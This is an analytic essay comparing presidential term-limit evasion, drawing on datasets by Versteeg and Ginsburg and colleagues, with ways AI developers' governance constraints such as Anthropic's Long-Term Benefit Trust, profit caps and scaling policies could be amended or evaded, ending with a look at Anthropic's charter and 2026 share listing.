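# Term-limit evasion and the durability of governance constraints on AI developers

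## Term limits, company constraints, and how to tell evasion from legitimate change

A presidential term limit is a constitutional rule that caps how many fixed terms one person may serve as head of state. The most common version allows two terms. Some countries let a former president return after someone else has held the office, and several in Latin America allow only one term. The idea goes back to the Greek city-states, which rotated their officials so that citizens would take turns ruling and being ruled. Latin American republics wrote limits into their constitutions almost from the start. The United States relied on an unwritten custom until Franklin Roosevelt won four elections in a row, and ratified a two-term rule in 1951. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) reports that 43 percent of the world's constitutions have executive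 term limits, and over 60 percent do where voters elect a president directly.

Some AI developers have limited their own future choices in a comparable way. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both chose unusual legal structures. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) explains that they did so on the theory that a company focused only on profit will make unsafe choices when those are more profitable. Such a structure is a constraint, meaning a rule or power meant to stop a company's leaders or owners from doing something they may later want to do. The constrained party, the person or group whose choices it limits, usually runs the organization and may one day want the constraint gone. Presidents have been in this position for two centuries, and there is a long, mostly public record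 of how they responded.

### What a term limit is for

A term limit matters only when a president is popular or has grown too strong to beat, since voters can otherwise remove a president they dislike. Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, therefore describe it as a precommitment, in which the public gives up a choice in advance because it does not trust the judgment it will make later.

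Incumbents have advantages that give reason for that distrust. They attract press coverage, set the agenda and may spend public money on staying in office. Voters lean toward the familiar name, and good challengers often decide not to run. Versteeg and colleagues add a slower danger, which is that over several terms a president can fill the courts and agencies with loyal appointees, until the president controls the bodies that should check the office.

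A future leader's word is not much protection either. Simón Bolívar, who led much of South America to independence, warned that "Nothing is more perilous than to permit one citizen to retain power", then argued for a lifetime presidency once he held office in Bolivia. Elkins (2021), in *Term-limit evasions and the non-compliance cycle*, discusses him alongside Gerardo Machado of Cuba, who campaigned in 1924 on a pledge to serve one term and said in 1927 that accepting re-election would dishonor him. In 1928, after a constitutional revision of doubtful legality, Machado won a second term, which was six years instead of four. Both men may well have been sincere when they made their earlier statements.

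Supporters also argue that term limits give rivals less reason to plot a coup, since rivals can expect a turn in office. They say limits also force parties to develop successors and may discourage people who want to rule for life from seeking office.

The main objection to term limits is that they take a choice away from voters. David Hume and Alexander Hamilton added that limits remove experienced leaders, perhaps in an emergency when the country needs them most. Hamilton also expected that a president with no hope of another term might use a war as an excuse to stay, and that former presidents would wander among the people "like discontented ghosts". Gouverneur Morris, another American founder, thought a single short term would tempt its holder to get rich quickly. Supporters predict instead that a leader with no election ahead will attend to the public interest. Ginsburg and colleagues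 found little research that could settle which is right, though they remark that the list of leaders who have called themselves indispensable is reason for skepticism.

They themselves see a term limit as a default rule that holds unless somebody gathers enough support to change it. Suppose incumbency adds ten percentage points to a candidate's vote, and amending the constitution requires the support of two-thirds of the public. An incumbent with 62 percent support would have won 52 percent without the advantage, yet the limit removes her. With 70 percent she can amend the constitution and stay. So the limit raises the support needed for another term from a majority to a supermajority. In this example the two-thirds threshold is arguably too high, since 60 percent would have been enough to cancel a ten-point advantage.

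Term limits are a good test case because a breach is easy to see. "Anyone who can count", as Versteeg and colleagues put it, can tell when a president's time is up. They contrast two clauses of China's constitution. The government routinely violates the guarantee of free speech and has never amended it, but when Xi Jinping wanted more than ten years in office, the Communist Party changed the text, although nobody was likely to resist him either way. A leader can ignore a vague rule, but getting past a clear one takes a visible maneuver that leaves a record others can study.

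### Violation, evasion and legitimate change

In the simplest case, a president openly violates a term limit by staying in office after the term ends, with no legal ground for doing so. Versteeg and colleagues found no leader who had done this since 2000. Leaders who wanted to stay instead amended the constitution, replaced it, had a court reinterpret it, installed a loyal successor or delayed the election. These are forms of evasion, which means defeating the purpose of a constraint through lawful or arguably lawful steps.

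Evasion is a form of what the legal scholar Mark Tushnet named constitutional hardball. *Constitutional Hardball* (Tushnet, 2004) applies the term to political moves that are "without much question within the bounds of existing constitutional doctrine" but in tension with the understandings on which the constitution rests. Those who make these moves believe a defeat could set them back permanently. In a second summary of the article, Tushnet allows that the legal defense of such moves may be thin.

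By custom, for example, American states redraw their electoral districts once, at the start of each decade. Pozen (2019) describes how Republican legislators in Colorado, Georgia and Texas passed new maps in the mid-2000s anyway. Likewise, Roosevelt's run for a third term in 1940 was legal but broke a custom that presidents had kept since George Washington. A constitutional amendment later made the limit binding. Company constraints also rest on customs, such as the assumption that a board will fill its vacant seats promptly.

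Calling a move hardball does not settle whether it was wrong. *Evaluating Constitutional Hardball* (Fishkin and Pozen, 2019) describes it as a common fallacy to assume that every aggressive move does similar damage to democracy. Landau (2013) introduced a narrower term, abusive constitutionalism, in an article of that name. It covers leaders who amend or replace a constitution to make themselves hard to remove and to disable or pack the courts that might hold them to account, which leaves elections in place but makes them matter less.

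The legal tools used to remove term limits can also restore them. *Healing Liberal Democracies* (Dixon and Landau, 2022) describes two cases. Álvaro Uribe had Colombia's constitution amended in 2004 so that he could run again, and his successor, Juan Manuel Santos, led the effort to restore the one-term limit. Rafael Correa removed Ecuador's limits in 2015, and his chosen successor, Lenín Moreno, restored them by referendum in 2018. Moreno's referendum also created a temporary council with power over judges, which dismissed all nine members of the constitutional court on the grounds that they were Correa's partisans. Correa's supporters called that a coup. Dixon and Landau think the council was right about the judges, but they concede that the line between repair and abuse can be murky. They advise judging a change by its effects in context rather than by its label.

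Scholars disagree about whether staying in office by lawful amendment counts as evasion, and the disagreement matters for companies. Ginsburg and colleagues regard it as relatively unproblematic, since the leader met the constitution's own requirements for changing the limit. Elkins, one of those colleagues, later counted lawful amendments as evasions because they break the bargain in force when the leader took office. His baseline is better for flagging cases to examine, since it catches anyone in power who escapes a limit that applied when they started. But it is a poor way to judge those cases, because amendments can have very different results. Fernando Henrique Cardoso amended Brazil's constitution, served one extra term and handed over to the opposition, whereas Alexander Lukashenko used amendment to consolidate his power in Belarus, which ceased to be a democracy.

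A legitimate change follows the proper procedure. It also either preserves the old rule's purpose or abandons that purpose with the agreement of someone independent of the party the rule constrains.

### Five constraints on AI developers

Company constraints address a danger that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call amoral drift, the tendency of public companies to shed social commitments under market pressure. In their model, a bidder offers a high price for a company and plans to raise profits by dropping its commitments. Each small shareholder expects that their own decision won't determine the outcome, so they feel no responsibility for it and sell. Boards anticipate such bids and drop the commitments themselves.

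*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that in private AI companies the pressure comes largely from employees paid in shares and from large technology firms that are both suppliers and investors. The constrained party may therefore include many others besides the chief executive.

Nonprofit control gives final authority over a business to a body that has no shareholders. It is meant to prevent investors from voting out or suing directors who put safety ahead of returns. At OpenAI, this body is the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes the directors of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC.

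Board appointment powers cover only the choice of directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Without a power like this, people who profit when the company moves faster would choose every director.

A profit cap limits what investors may earn and directs the excess to a charitable or public purpose. OpenAI offered investors capped returns after donations to the original nonprofit fell short. The cap is meant to weaken the incentive created by an unlimited payoff, which could justify almost any risk, and to keep the owners of a very valuable technology from receiving all the proceeds.

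McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that in an ordinary Delaware corporation, the norm is that shareholders' returns prevail when profit and safety conflict. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must instead balance shareholders' interests, the interests of those the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Its charter should stop anyone from arguing that directors have a duty to drop the mission whenever it costs money.

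Scaling policies, also called frontier safety frameworks, are published rules that tie a developer's training or release of models to risk thresholds and safeguards. They set out in advance what the developer will do if a model proves dangerous, so that it doesn't have to decide when a rival is about to launch and it has already spent money on the model.

Some of these constraints are easier for an outsider to check than others. A cap set at a multiple of the amount invested is almost as easy to check as the number of terms a president has served. A duty to balance three sets of interests is more like China's free-speech clause, because directors could neglect it for years without amending it.

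### The case for rules that can be revised

The best constraint is one that can still be corrected, because people who write rules early know little. Ginsburg and colleagues point out that nobody can work out the right length of a presidency in advance, because it depends on how fast society is changing, how many other bodies can block a policy, what alternative leaders are available, and which policy is at issue. A developer writing a release rule is in a worse position, since the rule will apply to systems that nobody has built yet. A risk threshold may catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones, and if nobody is allowed to correct it, the company will keep spending its testing budget on the wrong models.

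Rigidly protecting a rule can also do damage beyond the rule itself. Under the constitution of Honduras, a president who merely proposed changing the term limit immediately lost office. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya proposed a referendum that his opponents saw as a step toward changing the limit, and soldiers escorted him out of the country. Zelaya had pointed out that he could not benefit, because voters would choose his successor on the same day as any later vote on revising the constitution.

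Elkins sees a related pattern in flexible constitutions. Brazil's 1988 constitution, which legislators can amend with two three-fifths votes, survived Cardoso's second term. By contrast, Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get amendments past their legislatures, so they replaced their constitutions entirely.

Constitutional lawyers also see legitimate uses for amendment. Dixon and Landau list updating a constitution as needs change, letting a democratic majority answer a court it disagrees with, and renewing the public's consent. They warn that hardening a constitution against abuse may make it harder to repair. *Putting Abusive Constitutionalism and Populism in Perspective*, a post on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, goes further and calls Landau's remedies "needlessly conservative" for sacrificing the pursuit of just change.

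These arguments are strong, and a drafter who ignores them will probably produce a rule that people work around. But finely adjusted rules are less clear. Ginsburg and colleagues considered replacing term limits with a vote threshold that rises from a plurality for the first term to a majority for the second and 55 percent for the third. This would fit the problem better, but someone would have to measure the incumbent's advantage and set the figures, and supporters of a third-term candidate who won 53 percent might not accept that they had lost. Ginsburg and colleagues concluded that none of the alternatives they examined was clearly better, and that the crude simplicity of a term limit probably helps explain why people enforce it. Accepting the case for revision also doesn't mean letting the constrained party revise the rule alone.

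### Five questions to ask of a change

Anyone judging a change to a constraint, in a state or a company, can get a long way with these:

1. Who gains from it?
2. Did it come as the constraint began to bind?
3. Did anyone independent of the constrained party consent?
4. Did something of equal strength take the old rule's place?
5. Did the constrained party announce it beforehand, with reasons?

Whether leaders gain from a change can be judged by comparing their position afterward with the bargain they first accepted, which is Elkins's baseline. In a company, the comparison should include employees with shares and suppliers with investments as well as executives. A gain alone is weak evidence of evasion, because most sensible changes help somebody. The evidence is stronger if the constrained party could have excluded itself from the benefit and chose not to. Bolivia's 1880 constitution applied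 any change in the presidential term only to successors, and Ginsburg and colleagues suggest that such a clause might work better than the Honduran ban.

A president's term ends on a known date, but a company constraint may have no date. Judging the timing of a change to one therefore means identifying the event that would make the constraint bind, such as a model nearing a risk threshold, a funding round that would breach a cap, or a board seat about to pass to an outsider. Changes made long before any such event, when nobody can tell whom they will favor, deserve more trust.

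Consent is the easiest of the five to fake. Presidents who control their courts have obtained rulings that erased their term limits. For consent to count, the person giving it must not owe their position to the constrained party, and must be able to refuse without losing a job or money. The political scientist John Carey, whose work Ginsburg and colleagues use, separates extra terms that presidents negotiated with the opposition from those they won by referendum. The negotiated terms came with new limits on presidential power, while the limits that follow a referendum may be less effective.

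Those bargains also show what an adequate replacement looks like, because the president got more time in office but fewer powers. Whether a replacement is adequate depends on what the constrained party can do after the change that it could not do before. A duty to consult outsiders is a weaker constraint than giving them a veto, even if the consultation rules are long and detailed.

Advance notice matters because it gives opponents time. Versteeg and colleagues observe that an amendment campaign is highly visible and gives the opposition something to organize around. People who state their reasons in advance also take some risk, since events may prove those reasons false.

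The answers about consent and replacement should count for more than those about gain, timing and notice, so the answers do not add up to a score. Consent and replacement bear on whether anything still restrains the company, while the other three are mainly evidence of motive.

Harrow, an invented developer, has a scaling policy that requires any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power to wait 90 days before release while an outside laboratory tests it. Two years later, training has become cheaper, and the threshold now covers harmless translation systems but misses small models that are good at writing malicious software. Harrow decides to base the wait on what a model can do instead of the computing power used to train it. Here are two ways it might make that change.

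| Question | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | Harrow saves on testing harmless models, but some small models now have to wait | Harrow, and staff who plan to sell shares in the next funding round |
| Timing | Eight months before any large release | Nine days before its main new model would start the wait |
| Independent consent | Trustees with no shares, who sent back the first draft | None: the directors voted, and shareholders had chosen all of them |
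| Replacement | Same laboratory, same 90 days, and the laboratory sets the new thresholds | Harrow's own staff judge the model, with no minimum wait |
| Notice | Draft and reasons published four months ahead | A line in a list of updates, after the release |

Version A is a legitimate change, even though it saves Harrow money. Harrow could truthfully defend Version B by saying that the old threshold had aged badly, but Version B is still evasion. Suppose Harrow kept the laboratory and the 90 days but still changed the rule nine days before its main model was due to start the wait. The trustees could reasonably accept the new rule and insist, as Bolivia did with its presidents, that it apply only from the next model onward.

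## What the record of term-limit evasion shows, and how far it applies to companies

Two datasets on presidential term limits show that most leaders who reach the limit leave on time, and that most of those who try to stay succeed. Versteeg and colleagues studied the whole world from 2000 to 2018 and examined each case closely. Ginsburg and colleagues covered cases back to 1875 in less detail. These findings are easy to misread, so applying them to a company requires knowing how the researchers arrived at them.

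### How Versteeg and colleagues counted attempts

They looked at countries whose constitutions limited presidential terms at any point after 2000, leaving out some very small states and a few with unusual arrangements. They recorded every year in which an incumbent's last permitted term was due to end, which gave 234 term expiries in 106 countries.

Each case is the expiry of a term, so one person can appear more than once. Colombia's Álvaro Uribe appears with a successful evasion in 2006 and a failed one in 2010, when he reached the new limit he had obtained. The count excludes cases still open in August 2018, even where the outcome looked certain, so it omits Xi Jinping, whose second term ran until 2023.

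The researchers then used news reports and scholarly work to write a memo on each country. Each memo covered the same questions, including how the leader came to power, whether and how he tried to stay, how the public reacted and, if he failed, why.

Successful evasion is easy to recognize because the president remains in office, but identifying failed attempts took more judgment. The researchers counted any formal step, such as starting an amendment or filing a court case, but not talk, so they excluded Donald Trump's jokes about staying on. For plans that never became formal, they asked whether the incumbent had taken concrete steps and whether the plan had caused unrest. By that test, Zambia's president made an attempt when he backed a bill and dropped it the day before it was due in parliament. Argentina's president did not, because she never acted on a suggestion that brought large crowds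 into the streets.

Handing over to an ally is normal politics, so they counted it only when people in the country widely saw the successor as easy to control, for example because he was inexperienced or a close relative. They also included six cases in which the person who stood to gain was a former or future president.

### Sixty attempts and forty successes

They found 60 attempts, and 40 of them worked. Leaders who had first come to power in democratic elections made 46 of the 60.

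Leaders tried to evade term limits in five ways: amending the constitution, replacing it to restart the count of terms (the "blank slate" theory), having a court reinterpret it, putting a faithful agent in office while keeping control themselves, and delaying the election.

| Route | Attempts relying mainly on it | Share of 60 | Share as printed | Successes | Attempts using it as a second route |
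|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | 40 | 67% | 63% | 25 (63%) | None listed |
| Replacement | 5 | 8% | 8% | 5 (100%) | 3 |
| Reinterpretation | 6 | 10% | 15% | 5 (83%) | 4 |
| Faithful agent | 6 | 10% | 15% | 2 (33%) | 1 |
| Delay | 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 (100%) | 1 |
| All | 60 | 100% | 100% | 40 (67%) | 9 |

The table gives two sets of shares because the printed percentages contain errors. Six attempts out of 60 is 10 percent, not the printed 15, and the printed shares add up to 106 although the printed total is 100. The printed success rate for amendment is 60 percent, but the 25 successes in 40 attempts reported in the text make it 62.5 percent. The counts are consistent with one another, so they are safer to cite.

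Versteeg and colleagues write in their introduction that 66 percent of attempts involved amendment and 44 percent involved other routes. These figures add up to 110 percent because some attempts belong in both groups. Nine presidents combined two routes, for instance by amending the constitution and also arguing that their earlier terms no longer counted, and all nine succeeded. Twenty of the 60 attempts relied mainly on something other than amendment, and up to seven of the amendment attempts also used a second route. That makes at most 27 attempts, or 45 percent, which is close to the 44 percent in the introduction.

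Several of these success rates rest on very few cases. The 100% rate for delay comes from three countries. Senegal's Abdoulaye Wade counts as one of the five replacement successes because he won the legal argument that he could run again, even though he then lost the election.

Versteeg and colleagues also found that popular resistance stopped 12 of the 15 failed amendments, the president's own party stopped two and a constitutional court stopped one. Courts helped evasion attempts far more often than they hindered them, and played some part in 30 percent of the successful ones.

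### A quarter or a third?

Versteeg and colleagues' most quoted finding is that about one-third of presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay. But 60 out of 234 is 26 percent, and leaving out the six attempts made for somebody else's benefit lowers the share to 23 percent. The same mismatch appears in the abstract of a 2019 draft, so it is not a late printing error.

The published counts do not include the denominator for the one-third figure. If 60 attempts are one-third of the total, the total is about 180, some 54 fewer than the number of expiries. The most likely explanation is that those 54 presidents died, resigned or lost power before their final term ran out, since the one-third refers to presidents who "reached the end" of their term. The counts do not confirm this, so we can safely say only that the rate of attempts is between a quarter and a third.

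The rate varied widely by type of country. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of the leaders who reached the end of their term tried to stay. In well-established democracies with a long history of rotation, the figure was 18 percent, according to *The World Is Experiencing a New Form of Autocracy* (Defense One, 2020), the researchers' summary of their study for general readers.

### The longer record since 1875

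Ginsburg and colleagues compared the terms that constitutions allowed with the time leaders served. Of 644 leaders subject to a limit, 292 left office before it could affect them. About half of these left by regular means, mainly elections, and nearly a third lost power through coups or other irregular removals.

The remaining 352 leaders served at least until they reached their term limit. Of these, 89 (25 percent) tried to stay longer, and 71 of those (80 percent) succeeded. Among leaders who had taken office in a democracy, 15 of 160 (9 percent) overstayed, compared with 56 of 192 (29 percent) elsewhere. Ginsburg and colleagues set a low bar for calling a country a democracy, so the 160 include leaders of new and shaky ones. They conclude that limits are "surprisingly effective", at least in democracies.

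The route also affected how long leaders stayed. Those who amended the constitution typically gained about four extra years, or roughly one term. Those who replaced it gained about six, and those who suspended it about ten. Excluding amendments, 42 leaders, or about one in eight of those who reached their limit, overstayed in ways that Ginsburg and colleagues regard as a severe break in the constitutional order.

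Differences in method probably explain part of the older dataset's higher success rate, 80 percent against 67. Ginsburg and colleagues counted 18 failed attempts, although Versteeg and colleagues describe their own later survey as the first to include failures. But Ginsburg and colleagues warned that abandoned attempts are hard to detect in so large a sample. A plan that collapsed in 1890 may have left little trace, and every failure researchers miss raises the measured success rate. The older dataset also omits limits that courts removed by interpretation, and leaders like Vladimir Putin who stepped down on schedule but kept their power.

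Leaders still overstay their terms, but they now seem to go to more trouble to do it lawfully. Versteeg and colleagues cite nine cases from older data in which leaders simply ignored the constitution, the latest in 1993. They found none after 2000.

No comparable global count appears to exist for the years since 2018. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2023, updated June 2024) covers one continent and sorts countries by whether leaders kept, challenged or changed the limit. Individual cases suggest that evasion has continued. Côte d'Ivoire's president won a disputed third term in 2020, amid violence that, according to the Journal of Democracy, killed more than 80 people. Zimbabwe's two-term limit should make its president ineligible to run in 2028, but Daily Friend's *The constitutional coup* (2026) describes a pending amendment that would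 lengthen terms from five years to seven and could keep him in office until 2030. These cases can't be used to update the rates without a count of the presidents who left office when their limits required it.

### Why success rates make limits look weaker than they are

Presidents choose whether to try to stay past their term limit, and they usually have some idea of their chances. A failed campaign uses up money and political capital and damages a leader's reputation. Versteeg and colleagues therefore expect that a president who cannot win an amendment will either leave or look for another route. Those who leave are not counted among the attempts, even though the limit worked best on them.

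Suppose 100 presidents reach their term limits and 60 of them want to stay. Thirty of the 60 conclude that they have no chance and retire. The other 30 try to stay, and 20 succeed. The success rate among attempts is 67 percent, the same as in the real data, yet the limit has removed 40 of the 60 presidents who wanted to stay.

Nobody knows the real figure that should replace the 60, which also makes it hard to show that limits are strong. Some presidents who leave on time want to retire, believe in rotation or hope for recognition. The Ibrahim Prize for African leaders is open only to those who served no longer than their constitutional term. Versteeg and colleagues knew of no study that had estimated how many on-time departures are due to the limit itself. So the share of leaders who leave on time probably overstates the strength of term limits, just as the success rate among attempts understates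 it.

Selection also distorts comparisons between methods. All 16 presidents who proposed to abolish term limits entirely got their amendments, while 11 of the 15 who asked for just one more term failed. Versteeg and colleagues plausibly suggest that very powerful presidents ask for abolition and less secure ones ask for less. If so, the difference is not evidence that asking for abolition improves a president's chances.

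The perfect record of the replacement route needs the same caution. A president can rarely count on this route, because it usually depends on the country writing a new constitution. Presidents seldom start that process only to stay in office, because a constitutional assembly is hard to control and may produce a worse result for them. The reinterpretation route likewise attracts leaders who already control their judges.

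About a third of presidents' attempts to evade term limits fail, partly because leaders in repressive countries cannot tell how popular they are and so misjudge their chances. When people hide their real opinions under social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, a small protest can grow into a huge one. A chief executive could similarly misjudge staff who depend on the company for their pay and shares.

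### What carries over to a company

AI companies have everything that evading a term limit requires: an incumbent with resources, a text that restricts the incumbent, a procedure for changing the text, and somebody who decides what it means.

A chief executive has less power than a president over the outside world, but a great deal over the people who are supposed to supervise the company. Executives usually draft the board's agenda, control much of what directors learn, and choose the lawyers who write proposed governance changes. They often have a say in who joins the board. An outside director who attends a few meetings a year is in a weak position to argue that a change described as technical is more than that.

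A company may set out its commitments in a charter, a trust agreement or a published policy. Like a president, it has reason to follow the letter of a clear commitment, because an obvious breach gives investors, regulators or journalists something specific to complain about. Many company commitments are too vague for a breach to be obvious, so anyone checking them should consider, in addition to the five routes of evasion, whether the company is simply ignoring them.

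The procedures for changing these rules differ more. Amending a constitution typically requires a legislative supermajority, a referendum or both. Amending a company charter ordinarily requires a board resolution and a shareholder vote, and changing a policy may require only the approval of the people who wrote it. In each case, the strength of the constraint depends on whether the constrained party can gather the necessary votes without persuading anyone independent.

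A court normally has the final say on what a country's constitution means, and presidents who wanted a favorable reading had to control the judges first. In a company, the board, its lawyers or a group of trustees will usually decide what a commitment means long before a judge sees it. These people tend to be closer to the constrained party than a constitutional court is to a president, so reinterpretation may be easier in companies than in states.

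### Where the comparison fails

The most serious difference is that shareholders own a company and can legally change most of its rules for their own benefit, whereas a president does not own the presidency and term limits exist to protect citizens. When shareholders vote to loosen a restriction, they are usually exercising an ordinary right, not evading a rule. But several of the constraints that AI developers have adopted exist to stop shareholders from putting profit ahead of safety. A shareholder vote to remove one of these constraints is lawful, but the voters are the people it was meant to restrain, so it resembles a vote by the president's own party more than a referendum.

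Term limits also have defenders who gain personally from them, which company constraints often lack. Ambitious politicians benefit when a president leaves, because one of them gets the job. Versteeg and colleagues explain that parties risk losing members who have no chance to advance, which helps explain why two presidents' attempts to stay failed when their own parties turned against them. Few people inside an AI company gain anything when it delays a profitable model. Some may support the delay on principle, but those with shares lose money by it. A profit cap has a stronger defender, since the charity that would receive the excess has a financial reason to protect the cap, provided the charity's directors are independent of the company.

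A company's staff and investors can go elsewhere, which a country's citizens can rarely do in large numbers. This might strengthen a constraint on a company, because engineers who joined for the mission can threaten to quit if the company abandons it. It might equally weaken the constraint, because investors can refuse to fund a company that limits their returns, and staff can move to a rival that pays more. Which effect is stronger depends on who would be hardest to replace when the decision is made. Employees who care most about a constraint also lose their influence inside the company when they resign.

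Companies face competitive pressure that presidents do not face in the same form. A developer that waits 90 days before releasing a model may lose customers to one that does not wait. A chief executive with no wish for personal gain may therefore want to loosen a constraint, and may be right that keeping it would mean losing the market to a less careful rival. A chief executive who only wants the money can make the same argument. So a change made under competitive pressure is weaker evidence of bad faith than a president's late amendment, but it can still defeat the purpose of the constraint.

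A company is also subject to outside judges and regulators, who can order it to keep its legal obligations, whereas a president often influences the courts that would have to give such an order. The reinterpretation route failed in only one case, which was decided by the Caribbean Court of Justice, a regional court that no national president controls. One case is weak evidence, but it supports the idea that a constraint is safer when the constrained party did not appoint whoever makes the final decision. Some company constraints could therefore be more durable than term limits, but only if they are legally binding and somebody is able and willing to enforce them in court.

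Only a handful of AI developers have adopted unusual constraints, so there are very few companies to study. Even with 234 expiries, Versteeg and colleagues had only three cases that relied mainly on delay. The developers also hire from the same pool of staff and often raise money from the same investors, so what happens at one is likely to affect the others. Much of the evidence is private. An executive who suggests dropping a safeguard and gives up after one bad meeting leaves no public record. Because many company constraints have no expiry date, nobody can count how often one came due and was obeyed.

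### A list of routes to check

Some of these differences make company constraints weaker than term limits and others make them stronger. There is no sound way to estimate their combined effect, so the term-limit record cannot be used to forecast what companies will do. The two-thirds success rate does not mean that a determined chief executive has a two-thirds chance of escaping a charter, nor does the low rate of overstaying in democracies mean that a well-run company will keep its promises.

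The record shows that each of the five routes can work. Presidents have used them, in public view, to get past clear, written rules in their countries' highest law. Most company constraints have less protection than that, so it is reasonable to assume that a route is open until someone can name the person or procedure that closes it. This conclusion is modest, but it is enough to guide drafting, because a drafter can tell whether a route is blocked without knowing how likely it is to be used.

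Amendment is probably the place to start, since it was the main route in 40 of the 60 attempts. Versteeg and colleagues think presidents prefer it because it gives them the most solid legal footing. A company's lawyers have the same reason to prefer it.

It would be a mistake to check only how hard a charter is to amend, because leaders who find one route blocked often try another, as Fujimori and Chávez did when they could not get amendments passed. Bolivia's president lost a referendum on his term limit in 2016, and the next year the constitutional court removed the limit. A drafter who makes a charter very hard to amend should also ask whether the company could replace it and who would interpret it.

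## Checking who can amend the constraint: Anthropic's trust and its share classes

Frederick Chiluba, the president of Zambia, was due to leave office in 2001 after two terms, and his allies prepared a constitutional amendment that would let him run again. His party held most of the seats in parliament, but the amendment needed the votes of two-thirds of the members, and many of the party's legislators opposed a third term. Chiluba feared defeat and dropped the bill the day before it was due in parliament.

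Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, got a little further in 2006. His supporters wanted a constitutional amendment allowing a third term. It needed approval from two-thirds of each house of the national legislature and then from two-thirds of the state assemblies. Obasanjo's party had a large majority in the Senate, but the senators refused to pass the bill, and he left office on schedule the next year.

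Both presidents also faced public opposition, so the voting rule was not the only cause. But the rule let a minority of legislators stop the president by withholding their votes. Anyone who had counted only party members would probably have expected both men to win.

The first check on a constraint is therefore to find the procedure for changing it, list every body whose consent it requires, and identify who controls each one. The last step is to find the smallest group of people who could together give every required consent. If everyone in that group belongs to the constrained party, the constraint will last only as long as they want it to.

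Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a good case for this check because the company has changed its charter several times and outsiders have examined more than one version.

### How the trust worked at the start

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it began its explanation with externalities, which are costs or benefits to people outside a transaction. The public cannot bargain with Anthropic over a national security risk the way a customer can bargain over price. Anthropic's directors may take such risks into account, but they answer only to stockholders.

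Anthropic's solution was to issue a special class of shares, Class T, that carried the right to elect some of the directors but almost no claim on the company's money. The trust's five trustees would hold these shares and choose one of the company's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. They were to choose a majority of the board within four years.

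*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explains that it is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Most trusts exist for particular beneficiaries, such as somebody's children. The trustees of a purpose trust instead pursue a stated aim. Here that aim, like the company's own, is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

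This design constrains both investors, who might want profit put ahead of safety, and the company's leaders. In Anthropic's example, the trust could make sure the leaders had reason to test models for catastrophic risks before rushing to market. The founders belong to both groups because they run the company and own a lot of its stock.

Morley and colleagues list three ways to change the trust or its powers:

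- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree to one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the directors.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees.

The time limit on agreements with directors is sensible because once the trustees choose most of the board, the board's consent is no longer independent of them.

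Anthropic called the stockholders' power a "failsafe". There is a reasonable case for one, because the trustees choose their own successors and nobody could otherwise correct them if they became incompetent or unreasonable. Anthropic also described the trust as an experiment and said it is rare to get something like this right on the first try. The required supermajority would rise as the trustees' power grew, on the theory that the company would have more experience by then and mistakes would be more serious. This sensibly makes the trust easiest to revise early on, when its drafters know least.

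### What it took to overrule the trustees before the listing

Anthropic did not say how large the supermajorities were. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on terms outsiders could not see. It argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could "actually do anything that stockholders don't like".

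That complaint was fair, because a supermajority could mean 60 percent, which a few investors might easily reach, or 95 percent, which might be almost impossible to meet.

The same project later obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the charter set a lower threshold at first and a higher one from a year after the trustees' power had fully phased in. The phase-in was due to finish in May 2027 or, if sooner, eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. AI Lab Watch put the date at November 2024, so the higher threshold would have applied from November 2025. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gives two ways to meet it:

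- 75 percent of the voting common stock held by the founders, plus half of the Series A preferred stock, which came from an early funding round, plus 75 percent of the other voting preferred stock
- 85 percent of all the stock entitled to vote generally, leaving out the trust's own shares

In the first combination, founders and outside investors each had a veto. If seven founders had held equal amounts, any five would have had only 71 percent of the founders' stock, too little to approve the change, so any two could have blocked it. In the second combination, anyone who controlled slightly more than 15 percent of the votes could block it.

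Neither combination counted nonvoting preferred stock. This reduces an early worry that a few big investors, such as Amazon and Google, might form a supermajority by themselves, if their stock was nonvoting then, as it is now.

According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a charter amendment affecting the trust also needed the support of 75 percent of the board. On a board of five, that meant four votes, so once the trustees had elected three directors, at least two of those directors would have had to agree. AI Lab Watch thought this protected the trust considerably against charter amendments, but still worried that the trust agreement, a separate and unpublished contract, might contain other ways around the trustees.

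By October 2026 Anthropic had amended the charter again. In the post *Anthropic's corporate structure* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, loops (2026) found nothing in the new version that let other shareholders override the trustees. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of stock.

Even if the charter no longer contained an override, the trust agreement still might, so the failsafe had not necessarily gone. Morley and colleagues had written that the charter, the trust agreement and the company's main contracts with the trust all used the same amendment procedures, and loops presumed that the trust agreement still contained the override. Four days before the company filed its public offering documents, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor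 dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

A common mistake in the first check is to stop looking after finding a strong amendment clause in one document, when a second document can allow the same change on easier terms.

### Five classes of stock

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and by November 20 it was trading on Nasdaq. It told investors that it had a "novel capital and corporate governance structure", and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists five classes of common stock.

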